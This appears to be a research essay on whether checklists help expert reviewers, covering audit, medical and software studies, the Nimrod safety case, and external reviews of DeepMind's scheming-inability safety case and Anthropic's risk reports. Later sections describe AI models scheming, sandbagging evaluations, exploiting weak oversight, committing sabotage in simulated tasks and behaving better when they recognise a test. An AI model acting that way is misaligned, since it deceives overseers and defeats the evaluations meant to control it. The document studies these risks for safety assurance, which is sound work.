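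Many audit firms give their auditors a standard questionnaire of warning signs, or "red flags", to help them judge whether a company's managers are falsifying its accounts. Karen Pincus tested one in *The efficacy of a red flags questionnaire for assessing the possibility of fraud* (1989). Auditors assessed a case that involved fraud or one that did not, with or without the questionnaire. Those who used it considered more warning signs and varied less in which ones they considered. The questionnaire made no difference to auditors' judgement of the case without fraud, but in the fraud case, those without it judged the risk better.

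With the questionnaire, coverage and agreement rose, but the verdict got worse in the one case where it mattered. A journal editor or developer would find this hardest to notice, because the reviews would have looked more thorough.

In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting* (2004), Stephen Asare and Arnold Wright gave auditors a case that involved fraud. Auditors with a standard risk checklist rated the risk lower than auditors without one. Auditors who adapted a standard programme of audit tests designed less effective tests for fraud than those who started from nothing, presumably because the programme anchored them to routine checks that a dishonest manager would expect.

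One plausible explanation for the low risk ratings is dilution. Suppose a questionnaire has 40 warning signs and a fraudulent company shows five of them. The auditor writes "no" 35 times and may come away reassured, even if the five signs together are hard to explain innocently. An auditor without the form might notice only three of the five but concentrate on those. A safety case form that lists 40 possible weaknesses and then asks for an overall rating could have the same effect on its reviewers.

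### Using a list after forming a view

Auditors who had a questionnaire saw it while they were still forming their judgement. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (2013), Matthew Sibbald and colleagues worried that a checklist would disrupt the way experts normally read an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, so they also had experts use it to check interpretations they had already made.

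Fifteen experts interpreted 18 recordings under different conditions. They corrected more of their errors when they reviewed their interpretations with a checklist than when they reviewed them without one. The checklist did not noticeably increase the mental effort they reported. A checklist can therefore help experts without requiring them to give up their own approach.

Going back to the evidence also seems to matter. In another experiment from 2013, *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?*, Sibbald and colleagues had junior doctors examine a simulator of a patient's heart and lungs, make a diagnosis and then verify it with a checklist. The checklist improved the diagnoses of doctors who could examine the simulator again, but not of those who had to rely on memory. A reviewer who fills in a safety case form from memory after several days of reading is in much the same position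 as the second group.

A drawback of starting with a free judgement is that people may then use the checklist to confirm what they already think. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, some developers said they ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing their review. Several may have just wanted to be done. The checklist worked for the electrocardiogram experts because checking was a separate step with time set aside for it.

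### From a 31-page specification to a safety case

The requirements experiments look most like a safety case review, as several experts each read a technical document alone and report its faults. But the experiments depend on a list of known faults, and that list was incomplete. The Linköping researchers added to it after reading the same two specifications as the other researchers. Faults are probably harder to find in a frontier AI safety case than in a 24-page specification, because the safety case may rest on test results that outsiders can't inspect.

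Scoring reviewers against an answer key also tends to favour the checklist. In the Porter experiments, the researchers wrote the checklist from the same classification of faults that they used to define what readers should look for. An ad hoc reader would get no credit for finding a fault the researchers had not expected. Since the checklist still failed to beat ad hoc reading, this bias makes the result more convincing.

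Each checklist question takes reading time from an inspector who has two hours for 31 pages, but it hardly affects an expert under contract for several weeks. A checklist may therefore hurt a well-paid panel less than the Lucent figures suggest. When reviewers have plenty of time, satisficing is probably a greater danger than lost reading time.

Most of the faults are also local. An inspector can find an inconsistent data type by comparing two passages, and a developer who knows about MD5 needs to read only one line. The defeater about follow-up questions, however, concerns an inference. A scenario can direct a reviewer to such an inference only if the scenario's author already suspects that kind of gap.

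Of the three fields, auditing calls for the judgement most like a safety case reviewer's, although accounts are the documents least like a safety case. The company wants a favourable verdict, the evidence is mixed, and the auditor has to combine it into one conclusion about risk. The two audit experiments therefore deserve more weight than two experiments normally would, and in both the standard list did harm. Audit firms could draw their warning signs from past frauds, but people writing question lists for AI safety cases have no comparable record of failed cases.

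## Safety case review in aviation and autonomous vehicles

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, conducted a public inquiry into the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

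### The Nimrod's safety case

The Nimrod entered service in 1969 with a cross-feed duct, which carried very hot air. Engineers added a supplementary air-conditioning system to the duct in about 1979 and a permanent in-flight refuelling system in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve during refuelling, entered a bay further back and ignited on the hot duct. On that account nothing broke, because the valve and the duct both worked as designed. An earlier board of inquiry had thought it equally likely that fuel from a leaking coupling reached the duct, and BAE Systems, the manufacturer, said that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

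From September 2002, British regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems had started the Nimrod's safety case in 2001 and wrote the first two phases. The defence ministry's Nimrod project team wrote the third phase, finishing in 2005, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems had to identify and assess each hazard, but it left 40% of them "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague note that somebody should do further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the cross-feed duct, had both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's staff gave the impression that they had finished, and Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

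The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. It then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but even then no one looked at H73 properly.

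The safety case also contained plain errors of fact. The table draws on the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the ministry set up on Haddon-Cave's recommendation.

| What the safety case's authors wrote | What was true | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A detection and suppression system would deal with a fire in the zone | The zone had neither | Anyone who inspected the zone |
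| Crews used the cross-feed duct only to start the engines | It ran throughout flight to supply the air conditioning | Aircrew |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot ducts cooler | Some parts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition | Maintenance staff |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | There were 30 leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 | Maintenance staff |

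If the leak rate in the Nimrod safety case applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or about 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. A maintenance engineer would have spotted the mistake immediately, but operators at the Nimrod's base in Kinloss did not know the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton, gave full access to it.

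### How much of this was box-ticking

Haddon-Cave wrote that drawing up the Nimrod safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". The phrase describes people's attitude to the work, and the executive summary contains no finding about a review form. He traced the attitude to a shared assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already assume a system is safe will treat any format as paperwork, even one with no set questions.

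Haste and the division of the work also did damage. BAE's staff rushed and cut corners. The project team, which Haddon-Cave said "outsourced its thinking", left a relatively junior person to manage the task while the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20%. Each of the three organisations could assume that another had done the checking.

A different form of question could still have made some difference. If the ministry had asked QinetiQ "Has the contractor assessed every hazard?", QinetiQ could have ticked yes in good faith after the misleading handover. If it had asked for a list of the hazards still open, with a reason why each was acceptable, QinetiQ would have had to open the reports, and would then have seen that 40% of the hazards were unresolved. An expert reviewing without set questions would have found the same thing if they had read the reports, so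 the form of the question matters here mainly as a way to make a negligent reviewer read them.

H73 also shows the limit of reminders, since BAE's staff had already listed the hazard that probably killed the crew but failed to assess it. But nobody had recorded the danger that fuel could reach the duct from an overflow valve placed just in front of the bay, although crews had seen fuel come out of the valve and run back along the fuselage. A list with one item for each component would probably have missed that danger, much as a question for each cooling system would have missed the cables at Browns Ferry.

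Some of Haddon-Cave's broader complaints do concern format. He objected to safety cases that all follow the same mechanical layout or give trivial and catastrophic hazards equal attention. He also complained that auditors look at the process and ignore the substance, drawing on evidence given to Lord Cullen, who led several British accident inquiries. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, had told Cullen that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

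Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* covers the principles he proposed under the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. According to a public statement by Haddon-Cave, the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations by that December. The new regulator's manual still has a checklist on the aircraft's operating context in an annex, and warns about tick-box exercises a few pages later.

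### Kelly's four steps

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, published a step-by-step method for reviewing safety arguments in 2007. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which sets out a widely used way of drawing safety cases as diagrams, includes his method. It has four steps:

1. *Comprehension.* The reviewer identifies the claims, the reasoning and the evidence, and works out how they connect. If the authors wrote only prose, the reviewer may have to mark it up or draw the structure.
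2. *Well-formedness.* The reviewer looks for structural errors, such as a circular argument or a claim with nothing underneath it.
3. *Expressive sufficiency.* The reviewer checks that the authors have said enough for a reader to follow the argument, for example by defining their terms.
4. *Criticism and defeat.* The reviewer asks whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim, and looks for reasons why the claim might be false or the inference might fail.

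In the biological weapons example, the reviewer first sketches the top claim, the two parts that support it and the evidence under each. The reviewer finds nothing wrong in the second step, and in the third may ask what "meaningfully help" means and who counts as a novice. The defeater about follow-up questions should come up only in the fourth step, where Kelly asks reviewers to consider, among other things, how much of a claim the evidence covers and how directly it bears on the claim. A prompt of this kind would be "How directly do one-off protocol questions measure the help that a determined user could get?"

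Kelly's method makes box-ticking difficult at the start because a reviewer has to produce a sketch before criticising anything. It is similar in this way to the scenarios that helped the inspectors at Lucent. The method's weakness is that the second and third steps can take a lot of time and feel like progress, especially to a reviewer who knows more about argument structure than about biology.

Kelly's 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which the Military Aviation Authority summarises, gives an example of how a tidy diagram can hide a problem. The diagram contains a claim that the developers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, with a pointer to the hazard log as evidence. This would pass the first three steps because the claim is clear and has evidence attached. The Nimrod's safety case could have contained the same claim and pointer, and only a reviewer who reached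 the fourth step and opened the log would have found the open hazards.

### Ten questions for nuclear inspectors

Another common notation, Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), breaks a safety case into claims, the evidence for them and the arguments that connect the two. Guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains CAE and includes five standard ways to break down a claim. Authors can state it more precisely, substitute an equivalent claim, divide it into parts, calculate it from other values or support it directly with evidence.

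Each type of step raises its own question. A reviewer can ask whether the parts add up to the whole when the developer has divided a claim, and whether the two claims are equivalent when the developer has substituted one for another. The follow-up defeater is an objection to a substitution, because the developer replaced "the model cannot help a novice" with "the model scores badly on written questions". A reviewer who labels each step by type has a specific question to ask about it and doesn't need a form that anticipated the flaw.

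ONR also gives inspectors ten general questions, including whether the set of claims is complete, whether the authors have justified their assumptions, and whether each piece of evidence is compelling and matches "the real world situation". Any of the false statements in the Nimrod table would have failed that last test. Another question is whether the case addresses relevant counter-claims and whether its authors have applied enough critical thinking.

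All ten are yes/no questions, and an inspector could answer yes to all of them in a minute. However, ONR offers them as points to consider when forming a judgement, and inspectors don't have to submit answers. ONR also cautions that a detailed CAE structure can give an "illusion of proficiency and rigour" unless someone challenges it effectively and checks it against reality. Companies that adopted CAE software tools before they understood the reasoning behind CAE found the effort unproductive.

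### UL 4600 and the autonomous vehicle's long list

Kelly and ONR give their guidance to the reviewer, whereas UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles, addresses most of its prompts to the people who write the safety case. An assessor then checks that the writers dealt with them. The engineer Philip Koopman led the development of UL 4600 with the standards body Underwriters Laboratories, which published the first edition in 2020. The standard consists largely of requirements about what a safety case must cover, with long lists of "prompt elements" under them. It does not set a pass mark for safety or an acceptable level of risk.

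The prompts range from software faults to people damaging the vehicle's sensors. A prompt on sensor damage might read, in illustrative wording, "Does the safety case explain what the vehicle does when somebody has deliberately damaged a sensor?" The standard allows developers to leave out some prompts if they record the reason. This should prevent some box-ticking, because someone else can question the reason.

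According to the scope statement on the ANSI web store, UL 4600's lists are non-exhaustive, its requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams should add their own items. The fault-tree experiments give reason to doubt that such a notice has much effect, though a design team has months to look for omissions and knows its own vehicle.

The assessor's role is more of a concern. In Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman explains that the independent assessor mainly audits the safety case for completeness and traceability, checking that it covers every required topic and that a reader can follow each claim to its evidence. Experts on the development team carry out the substantive technical assessment. The independent assessor may also be an employee of the company, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters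 Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

Under this arrangement, the independent person judges the paperwork and leaves the substance to the people with the most reason to want a favourable answer. This resembles the audits Major Holden complained about. A false statement about a fire suppression system would pass if the authors had attached a document to it. Underwriters Laboratories reports in *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* that it revised the text on self-assessment and independent assessment in March 2022, so the assessors' role may now differ somewhat from the one Koopman described.

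The long list is still useful to a company that builds many similar vehicles, because it records what engineers have learned from earlier designs and accidents and helps the team notice an omission while they can still run the missing test. The statistician's suggestions at *Medicina Clínica* probably came too late for that.

### Whether the procedures find flaws

Real safety cases contain errors of reasoning that a careful reader can find. William Greenwell, a researcher at the University of Virginia, and two colleagues examined three industrial safety cases, two on European air traffic management and one on a Swiss nuclear waste repository. In their report, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight concluded that logical fallacies were significant in number and followed common themes. They turned those themes into a list of fallacies for developers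 and reviewers, which Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) presented at a conference on system safety. The list includes circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence.

These results support using a list of common fallacies as a reminder, but they are much weaker evidence that such a list makes reviewers better. Greenwell and colleagues demonstrated the list on the same three safety cases they had originally studied, so it was almost certain to fit them. They also had no comparison group of reviewers working without the list. A fallacy may be harmless, since a badly argued conclusion can still be true. Checking the logic also would not have exposed the worst errors in the Nimrod safety case, which were false statements.

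Britain's workplace safety regulator has found similar faults in the safety cases it reviews, including assertion in place of argument, unjustified implicit assumptions, and major hazards that nobody identified and therefore nobody studied. Older industries can base their questions on this experience. Reviewers can see the first two faults in the text, but a fixed list can catch a missing hazard only if the list's author thought of it.

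No published experiment appears to have compared reviewers using Kelly's steps, ONR's questions or the UL 4600 prompts with others who reviewed the same safety case freely. Nor has anyone published a count of the flaws that inspectors found before and after adopting one of these procedures. Cost is probably part of the reason, since an experiment would need many reviews, which Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues describe in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* as manual, labour-intensive and dependent on expensive expertise. The closest available evidence still comes from the trials with software specifications, where procedures that made readers do something sometimes helped and plain checklists sometimes hurt.

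### Arguing that the system is unsafe

In a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued that setting out to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias. Reviewers are exposed to it too, because they start from an argument built to convince them. She proposed instead to assume that the system is unsafe and try to show how it could cause an accident.

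Haddon-Cave had made a related complaint that safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe without examining why its hazards might make it unsafe. The name "Risk Case" was meant to change that emphasis.

Defenders of safety cases reply that confirmation bias affects any assessment in which a developer supplies the evidence, and that an explicit argument at least shows critics which inference to attack. They also reply that good practice already includes this criticism. Kelly's fourth step is to attack the argument, ONR asks about counter-claims, and Assurance 2.0 makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. Kelly also wrote in 2008 that a safety case regime needs someone to challenge the claims objectively, and that organisations often train people to write safety cases but overlook the skill of criticising them.

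The second reply is weaker than it sounds, because it describes only what the guidance asks for, and the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser too. But Leveson's criticism rests on general psychology and on accidents. She did not test whether reviewers of safety cases find more problems when they try to prove a system unsafe.

Anyone can write her remedy into a fixed question. ONR's question "Is the set of claims complete?" would become "What would have to go wrong for this system to kill someone, and which claim rules that out?" In the biological weapons example, the reviewer would have to describe the most plausible way a novice could get useful help from the model despite its low test scores.

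Reviewers who try to prove a system unsafe raise more false alarms than neutral reviewers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in 100 safety cases have a fatal flaw. Neutral reviewers raise an alarm about 60% of the flawed cases and 10% of the sound ones, while sceptical reviewers raise one about 90% and 30%. Across the 100 cases, the neutral reviewers catch 3 fatal flaws and raise 9.5 false alarms, while the sceptical reviewers catch 4.5 and raise 28.5. That is about 13 more false alarms for each extra flaw caught. The extra alarms are worthwhile if a false alarm means two weeks of further testing and a missed flaw means a crash, but a decision-maker who sees alarms on a third of all cases may start to ignore them.

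Yuan and Kelly propose organising part of the review as a dialogue, in which one party defends the argument and the other challenges it. They point out that the usual notations do little to help someone question an assumption. In a dialogue, the defender could clear up a false alarm on the spot, but could also talk a reviewer out of a real objection, as Porter and Votta suspected colleagues did in inspection meetings.

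## One AI safety case reviewed freely and then by a set method

The closest thing to a comparison of free and structured review of a safety case is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Stephen Barrett and five others first read the safety case with few instructions and wrote down their doubts, then spent six weeks going through it again by a set method. The safety case was Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means pursuing goals of its own while hiding them from the people in charge.

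### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025, together with the tests it depends on. They had in mind a model working inside the company that might sabotage code or research, or steer people into bad decisions. Simplified, the argument goes like this:

1. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company.
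2. Companies will watch AI agents at least as closely, so a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans.
3. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows what it is and how people are using it, and can exploit that knowledge.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven tests of situational awareness.
5. So it lacks at least one of the two abilities it would need, and could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

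DeepMind listed defeaters alongside the argument, such as the possibility that a model acts too fast for people to review its actions, but still expected the case to hold in the near future.

How harshly to judge this depends on what DeepMind wanted the case to do. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report on the models, mentions tests for deceptive alignment and says that assurance evaluations inform release decisions. But version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, describes its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and for illustration only, and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Barrett's team members each wrote down what the case might be for and came up with 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

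The team decided to hold the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision. Some of their complaints, such as the lack of a hazard log or a numerical risk target, would be unfair to a research paper that includes a sketch of a safety case.

### The method

The team used Assurance 2.0, whose treatment of defeaters came up at the start. *Assurance 2.0* asks for three other things that matter here.

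The logic should be deductive wherever possible, so that the lower claims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. The argument in the biological weapons example would need an extra claim that the experts' list of difficult laboratory steps is complete. If the list were incomplete, the model could be unable to help with any listed step and still help with one that nobody thought of.

The evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. If *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence, one measure of this is

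(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)),

which is near 1 for strong evidence and 0 for evidence that is equally likely either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without situational awareness fails DeepMind's tests 95% of the time, and that a model which has it, but only shows it with the help of tools and memory, fails them 60% of the time. The measure is then 0.35/1.55, or about 0.23. If a capable model would fail on purpose to look harmless (testers call this sandbagging), it would fail as often as an incapable one, and the measure drops to 0.

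Finally, reviewers can build a countercase, a safety case for the opposite conclusion. It needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who invented Assurance 2.0, suggest having a separate team build it.

Bloomfield also helped to design Barrett's review and write it up. Ciolkowski found that a method's inventors tend to get favourable results, which is a reason for some caution about what follows.

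### What the free reading found

Each member first read the safety case alone, wrote down initial doubts and gave an opinion on whether the case was complete. The team leader then sorted the doubts and assigned each person part of the structured work.

The reviewers report that many of the points they later developed came up as initial doubts during the free reading, at least once they had pooled everyone's notes, and that they could already tell the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, testing AI models and safety engineering spotted more. Some of the six had never worked on a safety case before.

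At the end of the project the team went back to the initial list to see what the structured review had failed to develop. They name four significant points:

- The case is about whether the model is capable of scheming, and leaves out whether it is inclined to.
- It treats capability as all or nothing, although a model could be partly capable.
- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
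- The text calls itself an inability argument, but it leans on human oversight, which belongs to a different kind of argument.

The structured work touched on some of these points. The reviewers write elsewhere that situational awareness should not be treated as a binary property, and one of their countercases attacks the reliance on oversight. The point about inclination seems to be almost entirely missing.

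The reviewers say they might have developed these points with more time. The format may also have contributed, because their list ties each defeater to a particular box in the diagram of the argument, and a complaint that DeepMind has made the wrong kind of argument doesn't clearly belong to any box. Reviewers using a checklist can similarly miss flaws that none of its items cover, but this team had kept its first notes and could see what was missing.

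### What the method added

The review does not include the full list of initial doubts, so outsiders cannot count exactly how many concerns first appeared under the method. The defeaters allow a rough estimate. The appendix on logic lists 20 of them (the labels skip two numbers, so there may once have been 22) and marks those that DeepMind had already raised. The table sorts the other ten by what a reader would have to do to notice them. This sorting is a judgement that the reviewers did not make.

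| What it takes to notice the defeater | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading DeepMind's own list | 10 | The human results used for comparison are few and noisy |
| Reading the rest of the paper closely | 3 | The top claim is broader than the argument for it |
| Checking the logic | 2 | A model with only one of the two abilities could still do harm |
| Modelling the whole deployed system | 3 | Prompts and tools could supply the awareness that the model lacks |
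| Checking the cited papers or comparing the tests | 2 | The cited papers show no expert consensus on how much awareness is needed |

By this count, at most about seven of the 20 are due to the method, and probably fewer, since some of the seven may have been among the initial doubts. The three in the second row can be found without a special method. The team had even asked Phuong what the top claim meant before the project started.

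A count like this is weak evidence of depth. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard record for each defeater, warns that some defeaters mainly inflate confidence in a case, and recommends recording why each one matters and how severe it is. Barrett's list has no severity ratings, so it helps to look at how the seven would affect the argument.

The two logical defeaters weaken the safety case most. DeepMind assumes that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, so it needs to show only that the model lacks one of them. The reviewers object that a model with situational awareness alone might persuade employees to relax their oversight, and that a model with stealth alone might find the information it needs in its prompt. If they are right, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both.

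Suppose DeepMind is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two are independent. The chance that it lacks at least one is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 98%. The chance that it lacks both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The same test results therefore leave 2% doubt if the safety case needs the model to lack only one of these abilities, and 28% if it needs the model to lack both.

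The reviewers also noticed different things once they had a system model. DeepMind tested the language model more or less by itself, whereas an agent working in a company has memory, tools, permissions, monitors and human supervisors. The reviewers' model had 11 components, and DeepMind's tests examined one of them. The reviewers then worked out how such a system could cause severe harm, and several of the routes needed neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, a safety researcher mistakenly gives an agent a test environment with privileged credentials and an open internet connection. In another, staff hand over more and more work until nobody understands the system well enough to notice when something goes wrong.

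These routes are an objection to the top claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". They are a much weaker objection to the text of the paper, which is about scheming. DeepMind could answer much of the objection by adding "by scheming" to the top claim. That would make the claim more accurate but leave the company with no argument about the other routes.

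### Concerns that the method sharpened

The reviewers spent much of the six weeks making known doubts more precise. DeepMind had said that its tests of situational awareness might be too specific. The reviewers compared the 11 tests and found that nine followed the same pattern, in which the model has to realise that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. They estimated that the 11 tests amounted to about three distinct ones, which is much more useful to a decision-maker than DeepMind's general caveat.

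DeepMind had also admitted that people might supervise AI agents less closely than employees. The reviewers added cases in which ordinary oversight of people had failed. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included economic damage above $1 billion. By that standard, a mistake that nobody was trying to hide had already caused severe harm under normal controls, so a saboteur in the same position might not need to be very stealthy.

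They also read the papers that DeepMind cited. One of them argues that situational awareness helps a model to deceive, but it also discusses alignment failures that don't require situational awareness. DeepMind had used only the first point. An expert reading freely could have checked this too, but is less likely to do so without being asked to weigh each piece of evidence.

Some of the other objections arise from the method and would probably appear in any review that used it. One countercase is that systems able to cause severe harm need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which testing a system from the outside cannot establish. It would take about three billion tests without a failure to be 95% confident of such a rate. But this objection applies to every safety case built on tests of behaviour, so DeepMind learns little from it about what is wrong with this one.

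The instructions for each step also seem to have affected the verdicts. When the team weighed the evidence, it judged two of the stealth tests to be weak evidence that barely distinguished a lack of stealth from other explanations. In the countercase, which was meant to attack DeepMind's conclusion, the team treated the same two tests as weak evidence against that conclusion. The difference is small, but the people and the test results were the same.

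### What it cost

One round of review took the six-person team four person-months, or about three weeks of full-time work each. The team had little contact with DeepMind and spent part of that time producing material they thought the developer should have supplied, including the definition of severe harm, the system model and an analysis of how critical the case was.

The reviewers say that in a closer working relationship they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing material before going further. The free reading was probably enough to decide whether to accept the case as it stood. The structured review would have been more useful for telling DeepMind what to fix.

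The reviewers found weighing the evidence instructive, but it gave them no directly useful output. They did not publish numerical scores, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped, and instead used five categories from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They rated the situational awareness results as moderate confirmation that the model does not reliably show the behaviours tested, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the awareness that would matter in deployment. That contrast may be the clearest short statement of what is wrong with DeepMind's evidence, so the reviewers perhaps undervalue this step.

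They did not take the final step, estimating confidence in the top claim, because they thought it pointless while so many defeaters were open. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical confidence scores, and some thought that a number with no basis in reality was worse than none.

### Judging alone first

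The team's most transferable advice is for reviewers to form their own view of the main risks, the criticality of the system and the weight of the evidence before discussing them with each other, and to decide which parts of a case are weakest, and how much risk remains, before reading what the developer thinks. This is meant to prevent groupthink and to keep reviewers from focusing only on what the developer emphasizes.

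The losses in the Lucent inspectors' team meetings support this, as do the heart specialists' gains from using a checklist after forming a view. The fault-tree results also support it, because a developer's list of risks is like a pruned fault tree, and the reviewer has nothing yet to compare it with.

Barrett's team could not fully follow the advice because DeepMind had published its own defeaters in the same paper as its argument. The reviewers therefore read the developer's doubts while forming their own. DeepMind had already conceded half of the points on their final list. A commissioner could avoid this by giving reviewers the argument and evidence first and the developer's list of weaknesses a week later.

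### How far one review can be trusted

The comparison is between two stages of one project. By the second stage, the reviewers had already read the case once, had each other's notes, and had far more time, so they would have found something new even without a method. Separating the method's effect from the effect of these advantages would require another group that spent the same six weeks reading freely.

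The same problem affects an account from the practitioner interviews. One participant's organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first searched systematically for defeaters, it found "something like 25 problems" that it had not seen before, about a dozen of them hard to fix. This supports searching for defeaters, but the organisation was also looking again at material it already knew, which may explain some of the findings.

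The team had spent the week before the free reading studying Assurance 2.0 and its notation, which the reviewers give as part of the reason so many flaws were immediately evident. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends. An expert who had never heard of defeaters might have written a much thinner first list, in which case the method contributed more than the comparison suggests.

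There is no answer key, so some of the objections may be wrong, and DeepMind might have quickly rebutted several of them if it had taken part in the review. The method requires reviewers to draw a system, read sources and build opposing arguments, so it is closer to the scenarios that helped some software inspectors than to a checklist, or even to the set topics on which the evaluator METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Its success is therefore no evidence that a form with 20 questions would do the same.

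### After the review

Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied in public. It has changed its policy on the subject, although the timing makes it unlikely that the review was the cause. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026 on the company's *Frontier safety* page, includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, such levels are for harm that is significant but not severe, and reaching one triggers a risk assessment and proportionate mitigation.

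Two of the points that the structured review left undeveloped have turned out to matter. One is the confusion between inability and oversight, which is central to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. That paper reuses DeepMind's case as part of a larger safety case that relies mainly on oversight.

The other is whether models are inclined to scheme. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* put Gemini models through simulated tasks in which they could commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the scenarios, or up to 8% when the program running the test was trying to provoke them. Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised that they were in a test, which usually made them behave better.

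## Outside reviews of AI risk reports under set topics

Barrett's team chose its own method for reviewing DeepMind's safety case, but Anthropic gives outside reviewers of its risk reports a written list of topics. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published several reviews organized by those topics. These reviews are the best record so far of how AI safety experts answer set prose questions.

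### Anthropic's list

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, names four things that an external review will address:

- *Adequacy of information:* whether the risk report contains enough to assess the risks.
- *Analytical rigor:* how strong its reasoning and analysis are.
- *Areas of disagreement:* whether the reviewer disputes any key claim, and why.
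- *Risk reduction recommendations:* how Anthropic could reduce the risks further.

The reviewer also judges the passages that Anthropic redacts from the public version. They comment on how extensive the redactions are, whether the stated reasons are sound, whether the company has balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the redacted text matters to any of their disagreements. This list has the same wording in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July.

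All of these questions are very broad and call for prose answers. In the biological weapons example, an expert who had thought of the defeater about follow-up questions could raise it under analytical rigor or as a disagreement, but neither heading would suggest it to an expert who hadn't. The list helps mostly by requiring reviewers to answer. It also has no question about whether any of the objections would change the conclusion, which a decision-maker would want to know.

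Under the policy, reviewers must keep confidential information private but can otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review. Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days of receiving the report. It requires a full external review only when a report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for speeding up AI research and is redacted so heavily that a public reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has also been able to request a review. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

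### Three reviews under the same headings

Comparing METR's reviews from before and after the list would not show its effect, because the earlier review already had the same four headings. That review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), came out four months before version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic had also asked METR to judge the redactions on the same four points. Anthropic may have based the list on the pilot, or it may already have had the list in draft.

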